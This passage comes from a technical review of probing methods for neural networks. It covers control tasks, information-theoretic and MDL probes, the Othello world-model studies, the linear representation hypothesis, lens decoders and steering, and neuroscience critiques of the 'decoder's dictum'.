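| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large MLP could have reached its score mostly by memorising. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify individual words more easily from the first layer, which helps with both kinds of tag.

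Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the opposite policy of always using the strongest probe available. They took the aim of probing to be an estimate of the mutual information between a label T and a representation R. A probe q gives a lower bound on it:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

Here H_q is the probe's average loss on new data, measured in bits. If the tags have an entropy of 3 bits and a linear probe has a loss of 0.5 bits, the representation holds at least 2.5 bits of information about the tags. If an MLP reduces the loss to 0.3 bits, the bound rises to 2.7 bits. On this view, a probe with lower loss always gives a better estimate, and "learning the task" is the same as extracting the information.

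BERT computes its vectors from the sentence, so by the data processing inequality they cannot contain more information about its grammar than the sentence itself does. Pimentel and colleagues therefore compared the vectors with a control that keeps only the identity of each word, to measure what the context adds. For parts of speech, BERT gave a higher estimate of mutual information than the control in only five of eleven languages. Most of what a probe needs to label parts of speech is in the words alone. For the grammatical relations between words, BERT's estimate was higher in every language they analysed, but by 12% at most. Mutual information does not measure how easy the information is to extract, so the result left that question open.

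Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that includes the effort of extracting the labels. In their setup, two people have the activations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message, because a label that the probe predicts with probability 0.99 takes only about 0.01 bits to send. But the receiver does not have the probe, so the measure also counts the bits needed to convey it.

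In one version, the sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without any compression. Both people then train the same probe on these labels and use it to compress the next batch, retrain it on everything sent so far, and continue until all the labels have arrived. With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first batch, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(batch i + 1)

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i batches gives to the labels in the next one. A regularity that shows up after a few examples saves bits from early on. One that the probe has to memorise word by word saves little until late.

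Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo, using the same real and random tags and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives the code lengths in kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (words without context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
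| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At the input layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags. This can happen because each word always gets the same random tag, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The code was still much shorter for the real tags, because words with the same part of speech share features that a probe can learn from few examples. Code length also stayed stable across ten probe sizes, so it depends less on the choice of probe than accuracy does.

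None of the three proposals ended the debate. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argued that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent controls. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting a language model. The probe scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. It was therefore the least selective probe in the comparison, although it had been the most selective on a different test. The paper attributed the contradiction to the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Random tags depend on word identity, which the representation encodes, so the representation can also contribute to that success.

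Control tasks remain in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents them as a baseline for probes. Researchers now also adapt them to test for a specific shortcut they suspect a probe is using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will let a model recover the right answer. States from early in the chain do so more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. The control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis had a higher AUROC (the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one) than this control, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

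### Two descriptions of an Othello board

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs it traps. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer to continue lists of moves with legal ones, without giving it a picture of the board. They fitted a separate MLP probe for each square to tell whether it was black, white or empty. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), the probes' error rate was 26.2% for an untrained network and 1.7% for the trained one. Linear probes did poorly, so the network seemed to represent the board nonlinearly.

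Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels instead of the probe. When they labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, linear probes worked. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports an accuracy of 90.8% at the first layer, rising to 99.5% from the sixth layer on.

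A little algebra explains the difference. Let c be +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let m be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The colour of the disc, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

colour = c × m.

A linear probe can recover c and m if each has its own direction, but multiplying them takes a nonlinear probe such as an MLP. The nonlinear probes therefore decoded the colours correctly, but the multiplication may have happened in the probes rather than in the network.

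Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, rechecked these probes against what the list of moves already gives away. A decoder that knows which player placed each disc but ignores all flips gets 80% of the squares right. This is the floor. The full list of moves determines the board completely, so the ceiling is 100%. A probe's score then becomes the share of the gap that it closes:

U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

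The linear probe for black, white and empty scored 74%, which gives U = −0.30. Nearly half the squares are empty on average over a game, so a probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc would also score about 74%. For "mine", "yours" and empty, the floor was 81% and a linear probe reached 99%, closing 92% of the gap.

Garg's nonlinear probes for black and white closed only 45% of the gap, an accuracy of about 89%, whereas the original probes were right more than 98% of the time. The data may not be fully comparable, but the difference suggests that "nonlinear probe" is too loose a description to base a result on. The result depends on how well the probe trains as well as on what it could compute in principle.

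Experiments that change the activity give the better reason to prefer the relative description. When Nanda and colleagues added the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for a square to the residual stream, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, so the later layers respond to these directions. Follow-up work has extended the result to single-layer networks. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises a series of studies in which the model first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves. The same studies found a linear representation of which discs a move has just flipped.

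### Directions, circles and magnitudes

The Othello result became early evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that had used the phrase by December 2025, up from 5 at the end of 2022. They distinguish a strong form, in which every feature a network uses is represented as a direction, from a weak form, in which some features are. A single counterexample is enough to refute the strong form, but the weak form is hard to refute because its defenders can say that any feature not represented as a direction is one the hypothesis doesn't cover.

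In 2024, Csordás, Potts and colleagues found a counterexample in recurrent networks that store and generate sequences. These networks read a sequence one item at a time and keep everything they need in a single vector that they update as they go. Some of them stored the items at different magnitudes instead of in different directions. Lee and colleagues call this an onion, or concentric, representation of position.

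A small example with made-up numbers shows how this affects a linear probe. Let token A be the vector (1, 0) and token B the vector (0, 1). The network stores the first token's vector unchanged and adds the second token's vector multiplied by 0.1.

| Sequence | Stored vector |
|---|---|
| B B | (0, 1.1) |
| B A | (0.1, 1) |
| A B | (1, 0.1) |
| A A | (1.1, 0) |

All four vectors lie on a straight line, in the order of the table. A linear probe can read the first token, because B comes first in the top two rows and A in the bottom two. The second token alternates down the table (B, A, B, A), so no threshold on a weighted sum can separate the two cases. Dividing by the total doesn't help, since the total is always 1.1. A decoder that identifies the first token, subtracts it and multiplies the remainder by ten recovers the second token perfectly. A researcher with only linear probes would conclude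 that this network stores only the first token.

Later counterexamples come from language models. Lee and colleagues list studies in which GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and others in which larger models arrange numbers along a spiral. A linear probe can separate any one of seven points on a circle from the other six, so it may identify the day correctly and still give a false picture, because no single direction runs from Monday to Sunday. A linear probe may also succeed on one relation and fail on another that looks similar. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found a linear map from countries to their capitals but none from companies to their chief executives, apparently because companies and their chief executives appear together less often in the training data.

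### A ladder of decoders

A language model's own read-out can serve as a probe too. In the logit lens, which needs no fitting, researchers apply the model's final LayerNorm and unembedding to the residual stream at an earlier layer and see which tokens score highest. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) used it as the first in a series of three decoders.

The study tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B on twelve tasks, which made 72 combinations of model and task. The tasks included naming a country's capital, a word's first letter and an object's usual colour. Nadaf gave the models questions without worked examples and checked whether the right answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens at any layer. A combination counted as readable if this happened for more than 10% of the questions.

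The second decoder, the tuned lens, first rescaled and shifted each entry of the vector to correct for differences between layers. The third was an MLP with 1,024 hidden units, which Nadaf trained on 80% of the words in each task and tested on the rest.

| First decoder to recover the answer | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 61 |
| Tuned lens | 1 |
| Nonlinear probe | 5 |
| None of the three | 5 |

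The counts are slightly inconsistent, because the combination under the tuned lens also appears among the five for the nonlinear probe, but either way the choice of decoder made no difference for most combinations. It made a very large difference for first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma model, where both lenses gave the right answer for 8.1% of the words and the nonlinear probe for 91.2%. The probe worked best at layer 38 of 42, so the letter seems to be available near the model's output in a form that the unembedding cannot read.

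Nadaf also trained a control version of each nonlinear probe on shuffled answers. For object colours, the real probes put the right answer in their top ten for 82–88% of the objects across the six models, but the control probes did so for 88–99%. Few colours are common, so a probe that ignores the object and lists the ten most frequent colours will usually include the right one. Nadaf required each real probe to beat its control by at least 5 points, so all six failed despite their high accuracy.

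The paper's title refers to a comparison between decoding and steering. For each task, Nadaf computed the average difference between activations with and without worked examples, and added this "function vector" to the residual stream. This made the model perform the task in ten combinations where the logit lens could not find the answer. With the base Llama model, for example, steering produced the right capital for 88% of the countries, while the logit lens found it for at most 5.6%. For the five combinations where all three decoders failed, Nadaf concludes that steering works through something that none of them can detect.

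That conclusion needs some caution because the nonlinear probes might have succeeded with a larger sample. Each task had only 60 to 95 word pairs, so the probes were trained on about 50 to 75 different words. In addition, the decoders used activity from runs without steering, in which the model may not yet have been performing the task.

The scoring may also explain part of the gap. At the last layer, the logit lens is the model's own read-out, so it should reveal any answer that the model is about to give as its next token. Yet when Nadaf applied it to the steered Llama model, it found the right capital for no more than 7.8% of the countries. A steered answer counted as correct if the capital appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, whereas the lens was tested only on the capital's first token in the next position. If the model often writes something else before the capital, the lens would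 miss answers that count as correct for steering.

### When a stronger probe adds nothing

Several other studies from 2026 compared linear and nonlinear probes and found little difference. In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) used recordings of four people speaking the same sentences in seven styles, including whispering and laughing. They fitted probes to four models that process speech, always training on three speakers and testing on the fourth. Linear probes identified the style with 82–85% accuracy at the best layers, against 14% for guessing. At 19 layers, they also fitted an MLP with 256 hidden units. Its accuracy was on average 1.0 percentage point lower than the linear probe's, ranging from 4.1 points lower to 0.4 points higher.

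The comparison with MLP probes makes a large and easily learned nonlinear signal unlikely, but it does not establish Koduru and colleagues' inference that the linear probes come close to the limit of what anyone could decode at these layers. An MLP can compute nearly everything that a linear probe can, so when it scores lower, the cause must be overfitting or imperfect training. With only three speakers to learn from, a flexible probe may pick up habits that the fourth speaker does not share. Training on more speakers could still reveal a subtler nonlinear signal.

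Similar comparisons exist for text. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, gave models written descriptions of someone turning left or right in a room. Linear probes recovered the direction and angle of each turn with more than 99% accuracy in most layers, and preliminary tests with MLPs led to the same conclusions. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, fitted probes to tell apart different kinds of wrong answers to medical exam questions, and MLPs did slightly worse than linear probes. A more flexible classifier raised the AUROC for predicting whether an answer was correct, but only from 0.720 to 0.734.

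A network can represent the variables in these studies without combining two separately stored facts, so a probe does not have to compute a product. The prompt gives the direction of each turn explicitly, and a speaking style affects many features of the sound. The choice of decoder matters more when the label combines simpler variables, as the colour of an Othello disc does, or when several items share the same directions in activation space at different scales.

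Probes with similar accuracy can locate the same information in different directions. Liu compared two sets of directions for classifying the wrong answers, one taken from the weights of fitted linear probes and the other from differences between average activations. The two sets differed clearly, but their accuracies were 51.2% and 51.5%, compared with 33% for guessing. Shared noise may explain the difference in direction, since the best weights also help to cancel it, as in the V1 recordings. Either set can be used to detect the errors, but a researcher who wants to change the network's behaviour by adding a direction has to choose between them and can't use accuracy to decide.

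Sometimes the input reveals the answer, so no probe, however strong or weak, can show whether the network inferred it. Garg re-examined probes that identify a user's age, gender, education and economic status from a chatbot's activations with 94–98% accuracy. A classifier that only counts short word sequences in the conversation reached 92–98%. The conversations came from role-play designed to reveal these attributes, so the probes' high accuracy is weak evidence that the chatbot had inferred anything about the user.

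### Starting from linear probes or from polynomials

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) gives a reason for choosing linear probes in advance. Transformers pass much of their information through linear maps, such as the unembedding and the maps by which attention heads copy information between tokens. Suppose one of these maps reads a feature from the activation vector h as the weighted sum w · h. Activation vectors with the same feature value must then give the same sum, so they can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The part of the vector that matters for the feature therefore stays in the same subspace in every context, and a linear probe can find it.

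The argument is valid, but Saurez and colleagues define the features in their theorem as ones that a linear map can decode, so the theorem cannot show that all features are of this kind. They acknowledge a similar limit for the part of attention that determines which tokens to attend to. They also treat the scores as a linear function of the final vector, which leaves out the normalisation in models like GPT-2 and Llama. The MLP layers of a transformer also read the residual stream, and their hidden units can respond to combinations that no single weighted sum captures.

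Their experiment is more informative than the theorem. They trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP output instead of the usual linear unembedding. In some runs, the network solved about 95% of new problems, but a linear probe on the same hidden states solved only about 20%. In other runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded. A network with a nonlinear output can therefore develop a code that a linear probe cannot decode, but it does not always do so. As in Orhan and Ma's networks, the read-out used during training affects which code develops, so a linear probe is a reasonable default only for a network whose own read-out is roughly linear.

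Lee and Kondor start from the fact that a network's coordinates are partly arbitrary. For any invertible matrix M, a model with final vectors h and output weights Λ gives exactly the same outputs as one with vectors Mh and weights ΛM⁻¹. A family of probes should therefore not succeed on one model and fail on the other. Linear probes meet this requirement because a change in their weights can undo M. Probes limited to a few selected products of vector entries do not, because M mixes the entries.

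They then prove that a family of probes with a limited number of adjustable weights can remain the same under every invertible linear map and every shift of the vectors only if it consists of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are the family of degree 1. Degree 2 adds squares and products, which is enough to read out the colour of an Othello disc or the dense and sparse patterns discussed earlier. A researcher can increase the degree one step at a time and report the lowest one that works, instead of jumping from a linear probe to an MLP of arbitrary size.

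Lee and Kondor tested degree-2 decoders on language by trying to decode from three Pythia models whether a subject and a verb agree in number. They applied 30 linear probes to each of the two words and fed the 60 scores to a second decoder. A linear second decoder had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.76. Letting it also multiply two weighted sums of the scores raised the AUROC to between 0.90 and 0.96, a gain of 16.8 to 20.0 points. A decoder that used every product of two scores did less well (0.82 to 0.87) because it overfitted.

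The gain does not show that the models represent agreement. Lee and Kondor took the subject and verb of each pair from different sentences to prevent the decoder from exploiting clues about the sentence. The model never processed the two words together, so neither hidden state can contain information about whether they agree. Each contains only whether its own word is singular or plural, and the decoder compares the two. The nonlinear Othello probes raised the same problem, but here the design guarantees that the probe does the comparison. Restricting a probe to a low degree keeps it simple but does not ensure that the network, rather than the probe, did the computation.

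The invariance argument also depends on the network's read-out. It applies to the vector that the unembedding multiplies, which most language models have already normalised. Before normalisation, a model could double its final vector on only some inputs without changing any output. In general, no single matrix M describes such a change, and linear and polynomial probes fitted to the unnormalised vectors can respond to it. A probe meant to detect only what the model's own read-out can use must normalise the vectors first, as the logit lens does.

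## What a claim of encoding must state

Nonlinear probes can do a computation that the network never did, but linear probes can mislead too. Ritchie and colleagues argue against what they call the "decoder's dictum", the idea that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, they have strong evidence that the pattern represents it. They are mainly concerned with brain imaging, but people who conclude from a probe's accuracy that a language model encodes a concept make the same inference.

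Suppose a population fires 20 spikes in response to a high-contrast grating and 10 in response to a low-contrast one. Suppose also that an ideal observer would be less certain of the orientation at low contrast. A decoder that checks whether the total exceeds 15 recovers the observer's uncertainty on every trial. By the dictum, this is strong evidence that total activity represents uncertainty. But the same decoder also recovers the contrast on every trial, so its success cannot show which of the two the activity represents.

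### The case against the decoder's dictum

Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind the dictum in four steps. First, successful decoding shows that the activity contains information about the stimulus. Second, if the brain uses a population code, some decoder must be able to read it. Third, a representation is a state that carries information in a format the system can use. Fourth, a linear classifier is similar enough to what neurons do with their inputs to stand in for the brain's own read-out. If all this is true, the brain probably represents whatever a linear classifier can decode.

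Ritchie and colleagues object mainly to the last step. Neuroscientists already distrust nonlinear classifiers because they can extract information the brain could not use. Ritchie and colleagues argue that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" too. Linear classifiers exploit any difference between conditions that a weighted sum can detect, whether or not later brain areas use it. Neurons may well compute weighted sums, but not necessarily the one the classifier found.

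Their best examples come from areas that physiologists understand well. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen in voxels, which are blocks of tissue usually more than 2 millimetres across. The columns of neurons that code for orientation in V1 are narrower than this, yet linear classifiers can decode orientation from V1 voxels. Researchers have proposed that voxels happen to contain unequal numbers of columns for different orientations, that V1's map of the visual field favours lines pointing towards the centre of gaze, or that the classifier picks up responses to the edges of the stimulus. V1 does represent orientation, but the classifier may succeed for a different reason.

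Comparing decoding accuracy between areas can be even more misleading. In one study, classifiers identified the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from the motion area MT and its neighbours, even though most MT neurons are tuned to direction and fewer than half of V1 neurons are. The likely cause is that V1 voxels have a bias in their responses to different directions that MT voxels lack. Failure to decode doesn't reliably show that information is absent, either. In monkeys, classifiers could not recover the identity of a face from MRI signals in areas where single neurons strongly distinguish between faces.

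These examples depend partly on the coarseness of MRI, but the logical gap remains in artificial networks, where researchers can record every unit exactly. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) concludes that a probe shows that a concept is decodable, but that saying the model encodes the concept requires evidence that the model uses it, since equally accurate probes can rely on different directions.

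Relating the decoder to behaviour helps, but Ritchie and colleagues do not think it is enough. In one experiment, people judged the shapes of objects, and classifiers could decode the shape category from early visual cortex and from a later area, the lateral occipital cortex. In the later area alone, decoding depended on whether the person had answered correctly, which suggests that only this area's information guided the answers. But activity can predict behaviour even when the brain cannot yet use the format of its information, because a later area may convert it first.

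One proposal is to replace the assumption about linear classifiers with a psychological model of how people use the information. Signal detection theory, for instance, treats a decision as a comparison between evidence and a boundary, and predicts slower responses when the evidence is close to the boundary. In two brain imaging studies of object recognition, people did respond faster to stimuli whose activity patterns lay further from a classifier's boundary. A comparable test for total activity would be whether people respond more slowly or less consistently to the same grating on trials with fewer spikes.

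Ritchie and colleagues accept that such results are not conclusive. The proposal makes the behavioural test stricter, because the structure of the activity must predict a pattern of responses, not just right and wrong answers. Still, several features of the activity may predict the same pattern, just as three features tracked decoded uncertainty in V1.

### What a linear receiver could use

Kriegeskorte and Douglas argue more modestly that if a weighted sum can recover a variable, a downstream neuron with enough inputs could too. They see the limits of linear decoders as partly a strength, because a limited decoder's success gives a clue to the format in which the activity encodes the variable. They also allow simple nonlinear decoders that single neurons might implement, such as radial basis functions, whose output depends on how close the activity is to a stored pattern.

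The claim that information is linearly decodable concerns what a receiver could do, and it is hard to dispute for recorded neurons. It is less secure for MRI, because no neuron receives a voxel's average blood signal as input. Kriegeskorte and Douglas say that activity represents something only if it serves to convey the information to later regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. On their account, linear decodability makes a representation possible, but researchers must still show that later regions use the information.

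Total activity passes their test because it is a weighted sum with equal weights, so a neuron with equally strong synapses from the whole population could respond to it. But a receiver that divides by the total cannot detect it, so whether total activity is "explicit" depends on the receiver. Even a linear receiver could not use the total to distinguish low contrast from other causes of uncertainty about the stimulus.

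### Sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality

Pohl and colleagues try to organise the evidence for a representation instead of relying on one kind of decoder. They distinguish four relations. The first three concern the activity r, the feature of interest s and some other feature n:

sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

invariance to n = 1 − I(n; r|s) / H(r|s)

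Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about the feature, s, that is removed by knowing the activity, r. Specificity is the share of the activity's variability that s explains. Invariance is high if the other feature, n, explains little of the variability that remains in the activity once s is known. Researchers can also calculate sensitivity with n held fixed, as I(s; r|n) / H(s|n), to check whether the activity carries information about s only because s and n vary together.

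In the first experiment with gratings, contrast determined both the total activity and the uncertainty. Suppose a second experiment adds random pixel noise to half of the images at each contrast. The ideal observer is then certain only when the contrast is high and the image is clean, but the total activity still depends only on contrast. The following measures assume that all four kinds of image are equally common.

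| Measure for total activity | Only contrast varies | Contrast and pixel noise vary |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to uncertainty | 1 | 0.38 |
| Specificity to uncertainty | 1 | 0.31 |
| Sensitivity with contrast fixed | Undefined | 0 |
| Invariance to contrast | Undefined | 0 |

The first experiment gives perfect scores for sensitivity and specificity, but it cannot test the other two measures because contrast and uncertainty never vary separately. In the second, total activity carries some information about uncertainty but adds none once the contrast is known. This result depends on the experimenter having thought to include pixel noise. Pohl and colleagues acknowledge that the measures may give the wrong answer if a study leaves out a relevant feature.

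Walker and colleagues apply the same four criteria to uncertainty, although they use "specificity" to mean sensitivity with other features held fixed. One of their examples shows why other features need to be held fixed. In an MRI study, people estimated the centre of a cloud of dots, and early visual cortex was more active when the dots were more widely scattered. Uncertainty and activity rose together, contrary to the Poisson account. But a scattered cloud also looks different from a compact one, so the activity may reflect the image itself rather than people's uncertainty about its centre.

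*Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer* proposes two further checks. If activity represents uncertainty about orientation, it should respond in the same way whether low contrast, pixel noise or something else causes the uncertainty. It should also not respond to uncertainty about other features of the stimulus, such as colour or shape. The total activity in the second experiment fails the first check because it does not respond to pixel noise.

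The fourth criterion, functionality, is causal. Pohl and colleagues regard interventions on the activity as strong evidence, provided the stimulus and task stay the same. In a 1990 experiment, electrical stimulation of MT neurons that preferred one direction of motion made monkeys report that direction more often. A similar test of total activity could use the earlier cue combination example, in which the visual cue indicated 0.7, the auditory cue −0.2 and the summed responses 0.4. If an experimenter doubled every visual response and a later area added the two populations, the estimate would move from 0.4 to 0.52, because the visual cue would gain weight. If each population's activity were divided by its total before the addition, the estimate would stay at 0.25.

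A population could pass this test even if it failed the test with pixel noise. An animal might treat total activity as its degree of certainty and so be overconfident about noisy, high-contrast images. The total would then represent the animal's own uncertainty but not that of an ideal observer. Walker and colleagues allow for this because they define uncertainty relative to the observer's assumed model of the world, which may be wrong. A researcher who claims that total activity encodes uncertainty must therefore say whose uncertainty is meant.

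### Choosing a probe for the question

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, distinguish five goals for probing and argue that each calls for a different design. Some goals call for an encoder, which predicts the network's activity from the features instead of the reverse.

| Goal | Suitable probe | Question about total activity |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether a feature is predictable | A decoder of any complexity | Does the total predict uncertainty at all? |
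| Compare sets of features | Usually an encoder | Does contrast or uncertainty explain more of the variation in the total? |
| Guide interventions | An encoder or a decoder | Which units should the experimenter change to alter the total? |
| Find out whether a feature is usable | A decoder that mimics the next stage | Can the next stage detect the total? |
| Discover structure | A simple mapping whose form is the hypothesis | Is the total proportional to precision? |

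Some of the earlier disagreement about probes seems to come from researchers asking different questions on this list. Those who want the strongest possible probe are mostly asking whether a feature is predictable, while those who restrict their probes usually want to know about usability or structure. Researchers go wrong when they answer one question and draw a conclusion about another, for example when they find a feature with a powerful decoder and conclude that the network can use it.

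Ivanova and colleagues do not accept linear probes as the default test of usability. Most transformations between the layers of language models are nonlinear, as are many computations in dendrites, so a linear probe may underestimate what the next stage can use. The probe may also overestimate this, for example when the next stage divides by a quantity that the probe can read. Ivanova and colleagues' advice works best in networks where researchers can inspect the next stage, because in a brain that stage's read-out is usually unknown.

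### What decoding from a language model can be owed to

Even a well-chosen probe may succeed because of information that was available before the network processed its input. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) reported that linear probes could recover the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures from the activations of Llama-2 models, and presented this as evidence that the models learn more than superficial statistics. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the analysis with static word vectors, which represent each word as one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. It represented each name as the average of its words' vectors, with no further processing.

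Barenholtz also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a fixed vector for each Wikipedia article and so distinguishes, for example, places with the same name. The table compares these vectors with two language models on the same places and people. R² is the share of the variation that the probe explains.

| Representation | R², latitude and longitude | Median error for places | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
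| Average of GloVe word vectors | 0.48 and 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec article vectors | 0.79 and 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 and 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 and 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Much of the success comes from putting places in the right country. A predictor that always gave the average location of a place's country would have an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Within countries, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the true latitudes was 0.35 for Llama-2-7B and 0.06 for GloVe. When Barenholtz left one continent at a time out of the probe's training, the predictions for that continent were, for every representation, worse than always guessing the average location.

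The choice of score affects how large the models' advantage appears. The article vectors match Pythia in R², but their median error is about twice as large, so Pythia usually places items much more precisely. The article vectors also have an unfair advantage, because they are already linked to the correct place, which a language model must infer from the name.

Static vectors also separated descriptions of pain from control sentences with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for 25 language models. They identified the right emotion out of twelve for 41–51% of short stories written without naming it, compared with 8% for uniform guessing. The stories still contained many other words that tend to go with the emotion.

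Decoding can therefore succeed because of fixed associations between words, knowledge of which person or place a name refers to, or further processing in context. Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack internal models of the world, and the comparison does not address what information they use. A network might rely on information about location that it got entirely from word associations. But the baseline does undermine the argument that accurate decoding must reflect something beyond such associations.

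### What a report on a trained network should contain

A report should start by naming the variable and explaining how the researchers measured it, including any proxy they used. "Uncertainty" might mean an ideal observer's posterior width, the strength of the input or the network's own confidence, and these can differ. It also helps to state the level of the claim, as He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommend. They distinguish claims about what a system achieves, the algorithm and representations it uses, and the units that implement them. Evidence that a network solves a task well supports only a claim about what the system achieves.

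The report should specify which read-outs it allows and why. "A linear probe" is usually clear enough, but for "a nonlinear probe" the report should also give the probe's size and training procedure. If the activity is divided by its overall size, the report should state whether the network does this before its next stage or the researcher does it during the analysis. It should also state whether the read-out was present during the network's training, when it could have shaped the activity.

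The choice of controls depends on what else could explain the result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of a probe that appears to detect a word's part of speech but actually detects how common the word is. Training a probe on random labels tests how much it can memorise, and training it on static word vectors tests what it could learn from word associations alone. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes conditional probing, which gives the probe a correlated feature, such as the word's identity, alongside the network's activity so that researchers can separate what each contributes.

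Evidence that a network uses information has to come from changing its activity. In amnesic probing, researchers remove the information that a probe has found and measure how the network's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) notes that such experiments found no necessary link between a probe's accuracy and the importance of the information for the task. It also says that the removal must be complete, because a network that still works may be using what was left behind, and selective, because a network that fails may have lost something else. Even a removal that meets both requirements may not show where the network uses the information. Ivanova and colleagues point out that removing part-of-speech information from an early layer can impair a network that does not process this information until several layers later.

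The last item is whether the conclusion also holds under a different, equally plausible read-out. If it does not, the claim may still be true, but only for the read-out it assumes.

### The sparsity result, filled in

For example, Orhan and Ma trained a network on coordinate transformation and concluded that the sparsity of its hidden-layer activity represented uncertainty.

| What to state | Coordinate transformation network |
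|---|---|
| Variable and measurement | Uncertainty about the sum of two positions; the reported correlations use the mean input activity on each trial as a stand-in |
| Allowed read-outs | For the network, one weighted sum of 200 hidden units plus a constant; for the analysis, the kurtosis and the mean of the hidden activity |
| Normalisation | None in the network; the kurtosis formula divides by the square of the variance, so the analysis normalises |
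| Training or afterwards | Training used the linear output; the researchers computed kurtosis and mean afterwards, without fitting a decoder |
| Controls | Mean activity as a rival feature (r = 0.09, against 0.81 for kurtosis); gain-dependent tasks, which showed the opposite pattern; ten runs |
| Evidence of use | A larger network used the frozen hidden layer to combine a third cue almost optimally, but this does not show that it relied on sparsity |
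| Another plausible read-out | The conclusion changes: after training with a normalised output, mean activity carried the precision |

The entries support the narrower claim that when rectified linear units learn a gain-invariant task with a linear output, their activity becomes sparser as the input gets stronger, while its mean stays nearly constant. Measuring precision itself on each trial would bring the claim closer to one about uncertainty. An untrained network would be another useful control. Orhan and Ma's mean-field model predicts that with random weights and biases centred on zero, mean activity would rise with the gain and sparsity would hardly change. If so, the sparsity in the trained network must come from learning.

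The largest gap concerns whether the larger network uses sparsity, and an experiment could fill it. Suppose eight hidden units have output weights of 1 for the first four and −1 for the last four. Changing their activity from (3, 3, 1, 1, 3, 3, 1, 1) to (8, 0, 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0) keeps the weighted sum and the mean the same but raises the kurtosis from 1 to 2.3. If such a change made the larger network give more weight to the first two cues, that would be evidence that it reads sparsity as certainty. The experimenter would also need to try changes of the same size that do not affect the kurtosis, since the larger network may be responding to individual units instead.

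### Whether a relative claim is still about the network

A claim about encoding can describe the network even if it holds only for certain read-outs. Many ordinary properties are relative in this way. Salt dissolves in water but not in oil, and its solubility in each is a property of salt. Similarly, once a researcher has fixed the family of read-outs, the amount of usable information no longer depends on anyone's choice. Xu and colleagues show that their measure becomes ordinary mutual information if the family includes every possible predictor. Mutual information, the apparently absolute alternative, is therefore also relative to a family of read-outs. That family is the largest one, and under it even the retina counts as encoding cats.

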